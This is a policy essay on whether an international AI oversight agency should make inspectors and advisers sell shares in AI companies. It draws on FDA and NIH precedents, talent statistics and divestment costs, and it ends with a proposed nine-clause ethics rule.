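The group was right that the FDA had many people to choose from, but Woodcock could also have been right about particular specialties. No cardiologist took part in an FDA meeting on whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart. Lurie and colleagues attribute this partly to a conflict of interest held by the committee's only cardiologist. Even when many independent doctors are available, an agency can lack the specialist it needs for a particular meeting if it hasn't arranged a replacement.

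Recent figures for cancer drugs also suggest that the difficulty depends on the field. GAO counted invitations, recusals and waivers from June 2018 to May 2025 for the committees that review opioids, and from June 2018 to September 2024 for the others.

| Committee | Invitations | Recusals | Waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | 673 | 57 (8.5%) | 24 |
| Opioids | 496 | 15 (3.0%) | 1 |

Among the 17 non-opioid drug committees in GAO's list, the cancer committee accounted for almost half of the waivers but only about a quarter of the invitations. One plausible reason is that many leading cancer specialists work with companies on drug trials. All the committees follow the same law, which lets the FDA grant more waivers where independent experts are harder to find. An AI agency might need similar flexibility for work that only a few people understand.

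That flexibility is easier to defend when outsiders can see how the agency uses it. The FDA publishes each waiver before the meeting, along with the type and size of the interest and the reasons for allowing it. But in 2019 it withdrew its guidance on identifying financial conflicts, which included a ten-step procedure, and it had not published a replacement by March 2026. GAO recommended that the FDA set a date for publishing one.

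Future vacancy rates will be harder to interpret because the FDA now holds far fewer advisory committee meetings. It held 38 in 2024 and 11 between January and early November 2025, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (2026) attributed most of the drop to a decision to phase out meetings on individual drug applications, which the agency considered time-consuming.

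### The NIH made its staff stop consulting and sell shares

Unlike FDA committee members, NIH scientists are mostly permanent employees, so a strict rule could make the agency lose its regular workforce. From 2003, newspapers reported that hundreds of these scientists consulted for or owned shares in companies that might benefit from the agency's work. On 1 February 2005 the director, Elias Zerhouni, announced what he called "drastic" reforms, according to Science News' *NIH tightens its ethics rules*. After strong objections from staff, the agency softened the rules on shares that August.

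| | February 2005 | Final rules, August 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting for drug and biotech companies | Banned, even if unpaid | Still banned |
| Shares owned by senior staff | Sell all shares in biomedical companies | Sell only holdings above $15,000 in any one affected company |
| Teaching, textbooks and medical practice | Allowed within limits | Allowed with approval |

The February rules also required senior officials' close relatives to sell their shares. James Battey, director of one of the NIH's institutes, announced that he would leave because of the rules' effect on a family trust, as reported in *NIH's new ethics reform stirs up trouble in house*. He stayed after the agency softened the rules.

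Other critics thought the rules covered too many people, since they also limited the shares that staff without senior posts could own. One critic told BioWorld that taxpayers gained nothing from preventing NIH secretaries from owning stock in certain companies. The objection was sensible because a secretary has little influence over which drugs the agency studies. The final rules mainly required senior employees to sell their shares.

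Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen told MDedge that the final version of the rules weakened the agency's earlier attempt to deal with conflicts of interest. He objected particularly to paid academic work, because industry often funded it.

### Did NIH scientists leave?

In the summer of 2006 the NIH surveyed its employees about the new rules, and about 8,000 people (48% of those invited) replied. NIH's *Memorandum on Ethics Survey Results* reports that 73% expected the rules to improve the agency's credibility with the public, but 56% expected them to harm recruitment and 55% retention.

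The respondents were much less worried about themselves. Two-thirds said the rules had no effect on their career prospects, and another 19% said the effect was positive, so no more than 14% could have reported harm. Scientists were more negative than other staff, as were people who had to act to comply, such as by selling shares. The agency-wide average therefore understates the discontent among the people the rules affected most.

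But personnel data for 2005 showed that the scientists resigned or retired at the same rate as in the previous several years. Raynard Kington, the agency's deputy director, said in California Healthline's *NIH Ethics Rules Affect Retention* that he would be among the first to argue for changing the rules if objective evidence showed that they were harming recruitment or retention, "but we're not there yet".

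The NIH's tighter rules cut the proportion of its faculty who reported consulting for industry from 33% to 8%. Four out of five thought the rules were too strict, and most believed they made it harder for the agency to do its work. But the researchers kept publishing at almost exactly the same rate, about 5.3 articles each per year.

The departure figures cover only the first year, and a scientist with a laboratory, a pension and children in local schools may take longer than that to leave. They are also weak evidence of the original share rule's effect, because the softer version replaced it after about six months. If the NIH had forced every senior official to sell every biomedical share, others besides Battey might have announced that they were leaving.

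An agency's resignation rate also leaves out people who never apply. The NIH planned to telephone potential recruits to ask about this. That was a good idea, because a new agency has no existing staff and depends entirely on whether people are willing to join.

### What carries over to AI?

The NIH's experience shows most clearly that people are bad at predicting how many of their colleagues will quit over an ethics rule. If AI researchers say in a survey that nobody good would join an agency that made them sell their shares, the agency should take the warning seriously but not treat it as a forecast. It could record how many candidates it loses and why, as the FDA does. After a year or two, it would have better evidence than any survey.

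The NIH's compromise on shares, which exempted holdings up to $15,000, would help much less in AI. The exemption spares people with a modest portfolio of drug stocks, and the NIH may well have had many of them. It would spare hardly anyone at Anthropic, where the typical employee's stake is worth millions. If an AI agency adopted the NIH's final rules, they could affect its recruits nearly as much as the harsher February version would.

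The cost of complying also differs. An NIH scientist who stopped consulting lost that income every year, whereas a researcher who sells shares keeps the money and loses only any tax and the chance of future gains. In this respect, a rule on AI equity is less demanding than it seems. But the NIH scientists could easily sell their shares in listed drug companies, while many AI researchers would have to wait to sell theirs.

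The biggest difference is in the supply of experts. In *Conflicted scientists*, McComas, Tuite and Sherman (2005) use "shared pool" to describe the problem that governments and regulated companies want advice from the same people. The 92 FDA committee members they surveyed generally thought the process was impartial but acknowledged that it was hard to recruit scientists who were both qualified and disinterested.

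In medicine, the pool of experts is large and spread across hundreds of universities, hospitals and companies. A cancer specialist with ties to one drug maker can usually still advise on another company's product, and the FDA can often find a colleague with no ties. Frontier AI experts, however, are concentrated in a few companies that pay them largely in their own stock. The FDA lost 5% or 6% of its contacts to conflicts of interest, and an AI agency that applied the same rules to former employees of frontier developers would almost certainly lose a larger share.

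Rules on current interests don't cover rewards that arrive later, and this problem would carry over to AI largely unchanged. Of 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on drug approvals, 66 later received payments from drug companies, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. The payments do not prove that anyone voted with a reward in mind, since companies also hire people for their knowledge. A frontier AI developer could offer far more than a consulting fee. A researcher who sold $2 million of shares to join an agency could return to the industry two years later and receive new stock worth more than the shares they sold.

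## Would strict rules shut out much of the field's talent?

A ban on owning shares in any AI company would still leave an agency with plenty of people who can weigh evidence on AI risks, write standards and design tests. But at a rough estimate, the agency would lose between a fifth and two-thirds of the candidates who have recently helped to build a frontier model. The range is wide because there is little evidence on how many of them would refuse to sell their shares.

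A strict rule bars experts who cannot sell their AI shares in time, and deters those who could sell but decide that the job is not worth selling for. It makes almost no difference to experts who never owned AI shares, such as a professor whose savings are all in a pension fund. Some industry researchers would sell, so counting all of them as lost would overstate the damage.

### How many AI experts work in industry?

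Industry's share of the field ranges from 11% to 92%, depending on the measure. Most of the figures below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics on AI. The figure for language research comes from *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025).

| Measure | Industry's share |
|---|---|
| AI papers worldwide, 2024 | 11.5% |
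| Papers on language processing with at least one company author, 2024 | More than 33% |
| New AI PhDs in the US and Canada, 2024 | 65% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 92% |

Companies' share of AI work is highest in the work closest to building frontier models. Universities write most of the papers, but companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, and universities alone produced one. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of those models, so outsiders can't learn how the models were trained just by reading what the developers published.

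The figure for new PhDs covers 442 people, of whom companies hired 288, universities 145 and governments nine. Industry's share has fallen from 77% in 2022 because universities almost doubled their hiring while companies hired about the same number. Between 2020 and 2024, universities and governments in the two countries hired 498 new AI PhDs. An agency with 200 technical posts could recruit from this group, their older colleagues and researchers in other countries.

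A doctorate is only a rough guide to who owns AI shares. "Industry" includes banks and carmakers, whose researchers may own no stock in a frontier developer. Many capable engineers also have no doctorate. Only 42% of the leading AI authors and inventors in the United States had one, according to Stanford HAI.

Bosten and Kleinberg labelled the authors' employers in 58,687 papers on language processing, the branch of AI that led to today's chatbots. Between 2000 and 2024, about 28% of the papers had at least one author from a company. That overstates industry's share of the researchers, because a paper by nine professors and one Google engineer counts in full. Fewer than 3% of the papers had only company authors. The method also misses professors who own AI shares but list only their university, so it can't show how many authors have a financial interest.

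### How many people would a ban exclude?

None of these sources counts the experts who own AI shares, so any estimate has to rely on assumptions. Suppose an agency has 100 suitable candidates for general work, such as standards and risk assessment, and another 100 with recent experience at a frontier developer. All of them would accept a job if there were no rule on shares. The estimate below assumes that:

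- 20% to 60% of the general candidates own AI shares, a range based loosely on industry's share of papers and new PhDs
- 80% to 90% of the candidates with frontier experience own AI shares, since developers pay their staff partly in equity
- 10% to 30% of the owners cannot sell within a year
- 20% to 60% of the other owners could sell but refuse

| | General work | Frontier experience |
|---|---|---|
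| Candidates | 100 | 100 |
| Own AI shares | 20 to 60 | 80 to 90 |
| Cannot sell within a year | 2 to 18 | 8 to 27 |
| Could sell but refuse | 4 to 25 | 14 to 38 |
| Remain | 57 to 94 | 35 to 78 |

The refusal rate matters most. Raising it from 20% to 60% in the most favourable case would increase the agency's loss from 22 to 51 of the 100 frontier candidates. Tripling the proportion who cannot sell would increase the loss only to 35, and that proportion also falls over time as lock-ups end.

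There is little evidence on how many experts would refuse to work under strict rules. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health did not leave at a higher rate in the first year of its stricter rules, but most of them probably had much less money at stake than AI experts who own company shares. Jacob Coxon gave up unvested Anthropic equity when he resigned over AI safety. People who leave on principle may be unusually willing to give up money, so his choice is weak evidence of what their colleagues would do.

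The number of people available also depends on how many leave AI developers each year. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If 20% to 40% of them do research, and 5% to 10% of those leave each year, between 53 and 212 experienced researchers leave annually. If one in ten of those would consider a public job, an agency could recruit between 5 and 21 people a year from Anthropic with no rule on shares, and between 2 and 17 under a full ban.

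These numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, frontier specialists would probably be scarce under any rule. An agency that needed 30 of them would have to recruit from several developers or wait for years, and a ban would make the wait longer.

### Three rules compared

The mildest rule would require experts only to disclose their shares. A stricter one would bar them from owning shares in the company under review, and the strictest would bar shares in any AI company.

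| Rule | Frontier candidates left out of 100 | Who remains | What runs short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose only | About 90 | Almost everyone willing to publish their finances | Very little |
| Own nothing in the company under review | About 70 for each review | Independent experts and owners of other developers' shares | Inside knowledge of that company's models |
| Own nothing in any AI company | 35 to 78 | Independent experts and people who have sold | Recent experience of training and securing the largest models |

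The first estimate assumes that the agency publishes the disclosures. About 10% of eligible senior UN officials declined to publish a summary of their interests in 2025, and AI researchers might react similarly. If only the agency saw the forms, it would probably lose fewer people.

The second estimate assumes three developers of equal size and experts who each own shares in one of them. For any one review, between 27 and 30 of the 100 candidates would have to step aside or sell, but they could still work on other reviews. The number would be higher if many people owned shares in two developers, as the example researcher does.

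Barring experts only from owning shares in the company under review has two weaknesses. It would let someone with $10 million of OpenAI stock assess an Anthropic model, although the result could affect OpenAI's sales. It would also become a full ban whenever the agency worked on a rule for the whole industry, such as a limit on computing power for training, because nobody who owned shares in any frontier developer could help to write it.

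The effect of a full ban depends on what counts as an AI company. If the term covered Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, the ban would affect many professors and civil servants who have never worked in AI but own a few technology shares. If it also covered index funds, it would exclude almost anyone with ordinary retirement savings. Most of these people would probably comply, since they could usually sell listed shares quickly and at little cost, but the sales would bring little benefit.

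### What would the example researcher give up?

The example researcher owns $2 million of shares in a listed developer and $500,000 in a private one. A full ban would force the researcher to sell both. Suppose the job lasts two years, the researcher can sell everything at the start, and the proceeds go into an index fund that grows by 10% over that time. To keep the comparison simple, suppose also that the job is with a US agency and a certificate of divestiture defers the tax.

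| AI share prices after two years | Value if kept | Value if sold and reinvested | Effect of selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall by half | $1.25 million | $2.75 million | $1.5 million gain |
| No change | $2.5 million | $2.75 million | $250,000 gain |
| Double | $5 million | $2.75 million | $2.25 million loss |
| Quadruple | $10 million | $2.75 million | $7.25 million loss |

The ban would make the researcher poorer only if the AI shares rose by more than 10%. Selling would also remove a large risk, since 93% of the researcher's investments are in two companies. For someone with $10 million of AI shares, every amount in the table would be four times as large.

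The tax deferral is not available at an international agency, so the researcher would owe about $566,000 at once if the private shares had cost $20,000. Most of that is tax they would have paid eventually. The lasting cost is the growth they would miss on that money, about $57,000 in this example.

Some people would still refuse, because selling their shares could mean missing a large gain. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and $965 billion shortly before it filed to go public in June 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Its value rose almost sixteenfold in those 15 months, so someone who sold $2.5 million of shares at the start could have missed a gain of up to $37 million. The actual figure would be lower, because Anthropic issued new shares to investors and each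 old share became a smaller part of the company.

Another increase of that size would take Anthropic's value from $965 billion to about $15 trillion, so past gains are a poor guide to what a seller would lose now. But people decide based on what they expect the shares to do. A researcher who thinks they will quadruple would expect to lose $7.25 million by selling, while one who thinks AI companies are overvalued may be glad to sell. A ban could leave an agency with more people who doubt that AI will advance quickly, or who expect governments to restrict it. The agency should watch for that when it chooses its experts.

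The researcher would also give up industry pay. Suppose a developer would offer $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in new equity a year, while the agency pays $200,000. Over two years the researcher would lose $1.6 million, made up of $400,000 in salary and $1.2 million in equity. This loss comes from taking the job, so it would be the same if the researcher only had to disclose their existing shares. If the price of those shares stayed flat, the researcher would be $1.35 million worse off overall, even after the small gain from selling them.

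An agency that wants more frontier specialists therefore can't rely on looser ethics rules alone. A waiver would let the researcher keep the existing shares but do nothing about the $1.6 million.

### Why did Collin Burns lose the top US testing job?

Shares had little to do with the best-known recent test of whether a frontier researcher can move into government. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. Burns had reportedly given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities.

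A Commerce official said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* said the administration had pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, but gave no source for the reason. That explanation is plausible because the Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in their dispute over military use of its models.

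Neither article mentions Burns's equity or suggests that he broke an ethics rule. If his ties to Anthropic were the problem, selling his shares could not have solved it, because he would still have been a former employee of a company the administration distrusted.

How much Burns lost depends on what "giving up" the equity meant. If he sold vested shares, he kept the money and lost only the tax and any later growth. If he forfeited unvested shares by resigning, he may have lost a great deal for a job he held for a few days at most. Other researchers may now hesitate to resign or sell before an appointment is secure, which would make recruitment harder even if the ethics rules stayed the same.

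His successors came from outside the frontier developers. Chris Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned in July after three months, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Raman had been the dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026).

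These appointments show that a government can find leaders for a testing agency without hiring from the companies it tests. They are weaker evidence about technical staff, because a director can manage testers without knowing how to run the tests. Fall's short tenure does not show that he lacked the right expertise, since politics may have been a bigger reason for it. By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

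Britain's AI Security Institute has had more success in hiring from developers. Geoffrey Irving became its chief scientist after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung became its chief technology officer after working at OpenAI. The institute's staff are subject to the civil service rules on shares, so those rules evidently don't keep every frontier researcher away. But these appointments don't show how much equity either person owned, or how many other candidates turned down jobs there.

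### What do the applicant numbers show?

The European Union filled all 60 seats on its scientific panel, and more than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats on the UN's. Three UN bodies reviewed those candidates, according to UN Secretary-General António Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General*. Both panels had a choice of experts, but neither result shows how a ban on owning AI shares would affect that choice, because a candidate with $10 million of AI stock could have applied to either panel without selling any of it.

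The posts are also part-time, so a professor can join a panel and keep a university salary. A full-time inspector would have to leave their job and perhaps move to another country, so many people who would join a panel would turn down an inspector's job.

Above all, the totals do not show how many applicants had hands-on experience with frontier models. The UN wanted members from many disciplines and parts of the world. An economist who studies jobs or a lawyer who specializes in privacy could be an excellent member but unable to tell whether a developer had properly tested a model's hacking ability. If only 2% of the applicants had worked on a frontier model, that would have been about 52 people, some of whom would have owned shares.

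An agency could collect better evidence by asking applicants about their experience and shareholdings separately. It could then count how many of the best-qualified applicants withdrew when they learned they would have to sell their shares.

### Are independent experts enough?

People who worry about strict rules argue that some knowledge exists only inside the companies. Kai Zenner, who worked on the EU's AI Act, made a mild version of this argument, saying that the best researchers often have links to industry. The argument is strongest for inspections. Suppose a developer reports that, according to its tests, its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon. Someone who has run such tests at a developer would know which shortcuts are tempting and which records would reveal them. A capable academic without that experience might see nothing wrong with the report and accept it.

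The Irish Council for Civil Liberties told the European Commission that it would not struggle to find excellent experts without conflicts of interest. The growing number of new AI PhDs in universities gives this view some support. Stanford HAI thinks the trend casts doubt on the idea that academia is losing its experts to industry. But these are recent graduates, and an agency also needs people experienced enough to challenge a developer's senior staff.

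In their paper on auditing frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues call for auditors who are both independent and deeply expert, and suggest that training could reduce the shortage of them. They want the number of auditing organizations to grow quickly without a loss of quality, and propose an accreditation programme with several levels of certificate and endorsements for particular specialties. An organization that lacks the necessary skills could hire subcontractors or join a consortium. An agency could likewise combine a university's statisticians with a security firm's testers instead of looking for individuals who can do everything.

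Training independent experts requires access to the models as well as teaching. An academic cannot learn to inspect a frontier developer from published papers if the company keeps its training methods secret. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share confidential information with financial auditors and security testers under strict terms. If AI developers did the same, independent experts could learn on the job, although their first inspections would probably take longer and miss more.

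Hiring insiders would not solve every technical problem. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of confidence that an audit could provide, and say that the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out that a company had deceived them about anything important. Former employees could help develop the methods needed to reach these levels, but even an agency that let all of them keep their shares would start without those methods.

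Experience inside a developer also goes out of date. A researcher who left two years ago may know little about how the company trains its current models. An agency that relied on former employees would need new ones every few years, and each new hire would probably own shares in an AI company. Independent experts with continuing access to the developers could keep their knowledge current without acquiring shares.

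Some researchers are leaving AI companies to work independently. In September 2026, Joe Benton and Josh Engels left Anthropic and Google to do independent research on AI safety, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). People like them could bring an agency recent experience with frontier AI without currently working for an AI company. But they may still own shares from their old jobs, so an agency with a strict rule would have to ask about their investments before counting them as independent.

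## Which rules would suit an international AI agency?

An international AI agency should probably ban AI shares for staff who inspect developers or make decisions about them. Outside advisers could keep their shares if they disclosed them publicly and took no part in the agency's findings. If the ban covered everyone, the agency would lose many of the few people with experience in frontier AI. Disclosure alone would let inspectors judge companies in which they owned shares worth millions of dollars.

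### What do existing proposals require?

Plans for an international AI agency cover chips in far more detail than staff. The UN Secretary-General and the Pope were among those who called for an "IAEA for AI" in 2023, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that there was no substantive proposal at the time.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a much fuller plan. Its draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. Training runs of more than 10²² calculations could start only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the largest runs would be illegal. The agency would also have to approve every transfer of AI chips. In an emergency,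 its director could change the computing limits immediately, for up to 30 days, and an official who knew of the change in advance could make a large profit on the stock market.

Articles III to V of the draft create the agency and put it in charge of training runs and chip stocks, but they set no limits on what its staff may own. National law might fill part of the gap, because the inspectors at training sites would represent their governments. Section 208 would probably apply to an American inspector on the federal payroll, while a Chinese colleague would come under China's rules. Two inspectors with equal power over the same training run could therefore face different limits on the shares they may own.

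Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, were stricter about jobs. They wanted the panel's core committee to exclude anyone who worked for industry or government or earned significant consulting fees from either. But they expressly allowed former employees, and their definition of a tie does not mention shares, so a researcher who had left a developer a month earlier with $10 million of stock would apparently have qualified.

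The most useful rules on shares come from proposals for private auditors.

### Should the rule depend on the job?

Brundage and colleagues argue that, in principle, individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, but they relax this in a footnote for most of the team. The lead auditor may not own shares directly in the audited company and must disclose any indirect conflicts. Other team members may own shares if they disclose them.

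Their reason is that many frontier AI experts hold equity, so excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors, while including them without safeguards would create conflicts of interest. They take a similar approach to recent employees of AI developers. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many of these people, someone who had just left a developer could work on the audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. Auditors would have to justify such exceptions and disclose them prominently.

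Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, endorse a stricter rule, under which any evaluator would have to step aside if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the company under review. The rule for lead auditors could allow nine shareholders in a team of ten, whereas this one would allow none.

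A lead auditor seldom runs every test, and a junior tester who decides how many attempts a model gets at each problem can greatly change its score. An agency should therefore base the ban on what people decide, whatever their job title. Anyone who chooses the tests, interprets the results or signs the report would have to sell their shares. A specialist who only explains how a developer's monitoring software works could keep theirs.

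Critics might object that a lead auditor without shares could be a front for a subcontractor who owns shares and does all the work. Brundage and colleagues reply that this could happen under any rules, so the objection is not a decisive reason to reject their rules. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which improved results in financial auditing.

Their reply is only partly convincing. Experts can use fronts even without a ban on shares, but a ban adds a motive to do so, because an expert with shares can no longer lead the audit openly. A signature helps if the person signing understands the work well enough to challenge it. An agency could also record who wrote each finding and have another expert, who owns no shares, repeat the most important tests.

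Stricter rules also make more sense when more depends on an audit's result. For the most limited audits, Brundage and colleagues would accept standard disclosures of interest. For more demanding audits, they would add cooling-off periods, tighter financial disclosure and payment by someone other than the audited company. They suggest the most rigorous audits might one day verify cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety. An agency that inspected developers on behalf of rival governments would have much the same task, so the lightest rules would hardly suit it.

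### Which shares should count?

A ban on owning shares only in the company under review can reverse an inspector's financial interest without removing it. Suppose the example researcher sells the $2 million of shares in the listed developer, keeps the $500,000 of shares in the private one, and then inspects the listed developer. The table below shows how a harsh report would affect the researcher's wealth in two situations. In the first, customers move to competitors, so the listed developer's shares fall by 10% and the private developer's rise by 3%. In the second, investors fear stricter rules for all developers, and both companies' shares fall by 10%.

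| Shares the researcher owns | Customers switch to competitors | All AI shares fall |
|---|---|---|
| Both stakes | $185,000 loss | $250,000 loss |
| Private developer only | $15,000 gain | $50,000 loss |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

A researcher who holds both stakes has a reason to be lenient. After selling only the listed shares, the researcher might gain from being harsh or lenient, depending on how investors react. The possible gains are much smaller, but the agency could not tell which way to correct for the bias. Evidence from the FDA points to the same difficulty, since advisers with ties to a drug company's competitors were more likely, not less, to vote for its product.

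Banning shares in the whole sector would solve this problem but would exclude anyone unwilling or unable to sell. If most frontier specialists would agree to sell, the agency might lose only slightly more of them than under a ban limited to the reviewed company, but if most would refuse, the wider ban could halve the number available. The agency therefore has good reason to apply the sector-wide ban only to people who carry out inspections or make decisions.

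The agency would also have to define the sector. The simplest method is to publish a list of covered companies, so that staff do not have to guess. The list should include frontier developers and their parent companies. It should also include chip makers if the agency had the powers that Scher and colleagues propose, because an official who could block a shipment of chips should not own shares in the company that made them.

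Index funds should stay exempt. Brundage and colleagues distinguish direct holdings from indirect ones, such as shares in a fund or company that has itself invested in a developer. They suggest adapting existing rules on auditors' investments but leave the details open. If covered companies made up a quarter of the example researcher's $200,000 index fund holding, the researcher would have $50,000 in them. A 10% fall in one company that made up 2% of the fund would cost the researcher $400, which is unlikely to influence anyone with an inspector's salary.

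Indirect holdings through a single company are harder to classify. A technology company that owns 10% of a developer might have so many other businesses that the stake barely affects its share price. Shares in an investment company whose only large asset is the same stake would be almost equivalent to shares in the developer. The list could cover any company that gets more than, say, a tenth of its value from frontier developers.

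### How could an agency make it easier to sell?

An agency should base its divestment deadlines on when people can first sell their shares. A fixed 90-day deadline would exclude people who cannot sell that soon. Both Tech Policy Press and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

The agency could instead require inspectors to sell their shares within 30 days of their first opportunity. Someone under a staged lock-up would sell each portion as the company released it, and someone with private shares would have to accept the first tender offer open to them. Otherwise, they could decline offers while waiting for a better price.

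Member states could require developers to let new agency staff sell their shares before a lock-up ends or a tender offer begins. The rule should apply automatically, because a developer that could choose whom to release would be doing its future inspector a favour. An independent valuer should set the price of private shares. Otherwise a developer could comply with the rule while paying a researcher $800,000 for a $500,000 stake.

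Early releases would probably not disrupt the market for a large company's shares. If 100 Anthropic employees with 100,000 shares each joined the agency, they would sell 10 million shares, about 0.3% of the nearly 3 billion options and other equity awards that Anthropic's staff held when the company listed.

Many full-time federal officials can defer capital gains tax when they divest, but American staff of an international agency cannot. Congress could extend this relief to them, and other member states could adopt something similar. For the example researcher, deferral would be worth about $57,000 if the postponed tax earned 10% over a two-year appointment.

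If a country refused to defer the tax, the agency could pay the $57,000 itself. But it should never promise to make up for gains that staff miss by selling. Suppose it agreed to pay the researcher the difference if AI shares doubled. The researcher would again profit from a rise in the price, which is the conflict the sale was meant to remove. Any compensation has to be a fixed sum that does not depend on later share prices.

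Many taxpayers would object to giving money to people who are already rich. This objection is weak against tax deferral for someone like the example researcher, who eventually pays the tax, but it becomes stronger for people with larger shareholdings. A person with $10 million of shares that had cost almost nothing would postpone about $2.4 million of tax and gain roughly $238,000 over two years, which is more than many inspectors would earn in a year. Limiting how much tax each person could defer would address most of the objection.

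Cash payments are harder to justify. Paying $57,000 to each of 100 recruits would cost $5.7 million, enough to raise the pay of 190 staff by $15,000 a year for two years. A raise would also benefit experts who never owned AI shares. And $57,000 would probably not persuade a researcher who expects to miss a gain of several million dollars. An agency with a limited budget should therefore prioritize tax deferral and early sales over cash payments.

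(Developers could help to pay the agency's costs without paying inspectors directly. Tech Policy Press published a plan for a common fund that would select and pay private assessors. Companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million each for the largest.)

### Who should decide and enforce?

The ethics office should not answer to the agency's director, who may want to hire a particular expert and also has conflicts of interest to declare. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would appoint the director and could recall them, so the director might hesitate to enforce the rules against an inspector whom either government favoured.

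*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body that would publish judgements about AI laboratories and investment funds. The paper's test of independence is who can remove members and who pays them. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. Their pay would come from a pooled account, with no contributor providing more than 20% of the money. The same design would suit an ethics office, although the 20% limit requires at least five contributors, so the United States and China could not fund it by themselves.

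Tucker and colleagues propose a similar separation for the UN's scientific panel. They want pooled funding and a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, which is part of a UN office with its own policy mandate.

The ethics office should publish what inspectors, managers and advisers own, in value bands, and the date of each sale. It should also publish a log of recusals. Such a log would have settled much of the argument about Emil Michael and xAI. This is far more public disclosure than the UN requires of its staff, and an AI agency might lose some candidates over it. But most inspectors would have little left to declare after selling their AI shares.

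The agency also has to check the declarations. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing private evaluators should review some cases at random, along with those that are high-stakes or have drawn credible complaints. The ethics office could choose declarations to audit in the same way. Brokerage records could reveal shares missing from a declaration, but the office would need each person's written consent to obtain them.

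Senior managers and inspectors who sign reports should not be eligible for waivers. For other people, the office should publish each waiver before the work begins, with the value of the shares and the reason nobody else could do the job. An annual limit would force the office to choose which waivers to grant. With 100 advisers and a 5% limit, it could grant five a year.

**Returning to industry.** *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside developers' offices, suggests a cooling-off period before an evaluator joins a company they assessed or one of its competitors. In the United States, senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they examined, and senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a senior financial post at a client.

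Because there are so few frontier developers, a ban that included competitors would keep former inspectors out of most of the industry. If a developer would pay the example researcher $1 million a year, including new equity, and the agency paid half of a $200,000 salary during the ban, the researcher could still be up to $900,000 worse off for each year of the ban. A ban of more than a year might therefore deter more candidates than the rule on shares. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that cooling-off periods can make recruitment harder, and rejects a blanket exclusion of people with past ties to developers as impractical and undesirable.

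The agency would need penalties beyond dismissal, which is a weak threat to someone with millions of dollars of stock. Employment contracts should make staff repay any gain from shares they concealed, and the treaty should state that their immunity does not protect them. Member states could also make serious breaches a crime, as section 208 does in the United States.

### A model rule

An agency could combine these choices in a short rule:

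1. The ethics office publishes a list of covered companies. It includes frontier developers, their parent companies and any other company whose value depends heavily on the agency's decisions.
2. Inspectors and senior managers may not own equity in a covered company. Shares owned by their spouses and minor children count as theirs. They may keep diversified funds and up to $15,000 of listed shares in total.
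3. Inspectors must sell within 90 days of appointment or, if that is impossible, within 30 days of their first chance to sell. Until then, they may not take part in decisions that affect covered companies or see unpublished findings about them. Senior managers must sell before they start.
4. Member states require covered companies to let new staff sell within 90 days, at the market price or one that an independent valuer sets. They defer the tax, up to a limit.
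5. Advisers may keep their shares but must publish them. While they own equity in any covered company, they may not draft or vote on findings or rules that mainly concern such companies.
6. Invited witnesses may own any shares. They must declare them in public before speaking and leave before the agency discusses its findings.
7. The ethics office may grant waivers only to advisers, and must publish each one before the work begins.
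8. For one year after leaving, inspectors and senior managers may not accept pay or equity from a covered company.
9. Anyone who breaks the rule must repay any gain, and the agency waives their immunity.

Invited witnesses resemble the cancer agency's invited specialists, who supply knowledge but do not evaluate the evidence. The $15,000 limit comes from US law, but here it applies to inspectors' total individual holdings across all covered companies, so they could not avoid it by owning a small amount of each.

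The table applies the rule to the example researcher. Much depends on whether the member states have carried out clause 4.

| Post | Developers must allow early sales | Developers may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Starts inspecting within about three months | Waits six months for the lock-up to end, then for a tender offer |
| Senior manager | Takes up the post within about three months | May never be able to start |
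| Adviser | Starts at once, but cannot draft or vote on findings about frontier developers | The same |
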